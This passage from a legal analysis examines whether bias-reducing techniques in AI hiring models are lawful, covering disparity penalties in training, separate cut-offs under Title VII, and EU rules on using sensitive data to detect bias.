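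Title VII's text also supports the company, because it can penalise an employer for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. It would be odd if the law also penalised the employer for adopting one. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court similarly said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to pursue diversity, and that being aware of race does not by itself invalidate the attempt.

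The argument against the company uses the test from *Feeney*, since the company chose Model 2 because it would pass more women and, with the same number of places, fewer men. A rejected man might be able to prove his loss by asking the court to run his file through Model 1. Banks and colleagues warn that, under the reasoning of *Ricci*, a court could call it discrimination to adopt a model that reduces both accuracy and the racial gap. Justice Alito has argued that a race-neutral admissions policy may be intentional discrimination if a school adopts it to change its racial composition. He was dissenting from the Court's 2024 refusal to review an appeals court's decision upholding such a policy at a Virginia high school.

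The company's position is strongest if the models are equally accurate and nobody has applied yet. It is weaker if the company has already scored applicants with Model 1, because *Hayden*, which allowed a choice made after the exam, came before *Ricci*. A company that keeps the old results and uses Model 2 only for future applicants would avoid most of this problem.

### Penalising disparity during training

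A developer can also make smaller disparities part of what the training program looks for. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, the program minimises

error + λ × |average score of men − average score of women|,

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.12, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.04. With λ = 0 the program prefers the first. With λ = 0.25 the totals are 0.23 and 0.22, so it prefers the second. The program needs to know the sex of the people in the training records, but the finished model does not ask for an applicant's sex.

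Defenders can say this is only an efficient way to find Model 2. A man and a woman with identical files get identical scores, and Kim would add that nobody was entitled to the weights training would have produced without the penalty. Critics can answer that the developer has written a group goal into the formula, and that some weights differ only because of which group has which traits. Ho and Xiang expect courts to see this as affirmative action. Banks and colleagues say a court could take the same view of retraining on data reweighted so that some groups' records count for more.

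In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley found a more practical problem with methods that use the protected characteristic in training but hide it when the model scores people. A model trained this way can raise women's average score only by rewarding traits that are more common among women. In their simulated hiring data, one of these traits was long hair, which had nothing to do with the job.

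Suppose only supervisory experience matters at the warehouse company, and men have more of it on average. The original model gives one point per year of experience and passes anyone with at least 5 points. Training it for equal results adds two points for having volunteered at a school, which more women than men have done, and the company raises the cut-off to 6 points to keep the number of passes about the same. The last column shows separate cut-offs of 4 years for women and 6 for men.

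| | Years | Volunteered | Original model | Trained for equal results | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 5 | No | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Woman 2 | 4 | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Man 1 | 5 | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Man 2 | 4 | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The retrained model turns away a woman with five years' experience and passes a woman with four, because only the second resembles a typical woman in the data. It also passes the less experienced man. Separate cut-offs for men and women always favour the more experienced of two people of the same sex. Lipton's team proved that separate cut-offs also lose the least accuracy for a given reduction in the gap. If the other inputs reveal everyone's sex, a powerful enough model can learn to imitate separate cut-offs without using sex as an input, so removing that input may change only how the preference looks.

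This does not rule out every use of protected data in training. Prince and Schwarcz's method for removing proxies and Karvonen and Marks's edits to a language model's activations are both meant to stop a model from relying on a protected characteristic, whatever the resulting pass rates. A company with that aim has a much better defence against a disparate treatment claim, although a strict colour-blind rule might still forbid it from handling the data.

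### Different cut-offs for different groups

Separate cut-offs are openly disparate treatment, because changing an applicant's sex changes the result. Congress has banned them in employment. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported some applicants' aptitude test scores as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice called race-norming. The 1991 law that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also forbade employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A court would probably treat an AI system's score as the result of such a test.

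The best argument for separate cut-offs is that the same score may predict different performance for each group. If women who score 55 perform as well as men who score 60, a single cut-off of 60 holds women to a higher standard. Kim's reasoning would support a correction here, since it removes a mistake. But the 1991 ban has no exception for mistakes, so the employer would have to repair the model or find a better one. Ho and Xiang's contracting cases might give a public body a constitutional defence if it were remedying its own discrimination, but they do not override a statute.

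An employer that uses a language model can unintentionally create something close to separate cut-offs. Suppose the employer adds an instruction to value diversity, and the model, which has access to the names on the résumés, becomes more likely to select women for interviews. A man it rejects could rerun his résumé under a woman's name and show that it passes. He would still face the dispute over intent, but the written instruction would be much better evidence than a rejected applicant usually has.

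### Sensitive data in the EU

European law is clearer about whether a developer may use data on protected traits to check for bias. The GDPR generally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It exceptionally lets them use sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the ordinary privacy rules apply to them.

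This permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The developer must restrict access to the data, use strong security, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 began as a Commission proposal to extend the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. In the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament wanted to keep the test of strict necessity.

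Permission to use the data does not make every correction lawful. In *Kalanke* (1995), the CJEU rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that did not apply if reasons specific to the male candidate favoured him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified man. A lower cut-off for women would probably fail for the same reason. The court has not said whether training a model with a penalty for disparity would also be unlawful.
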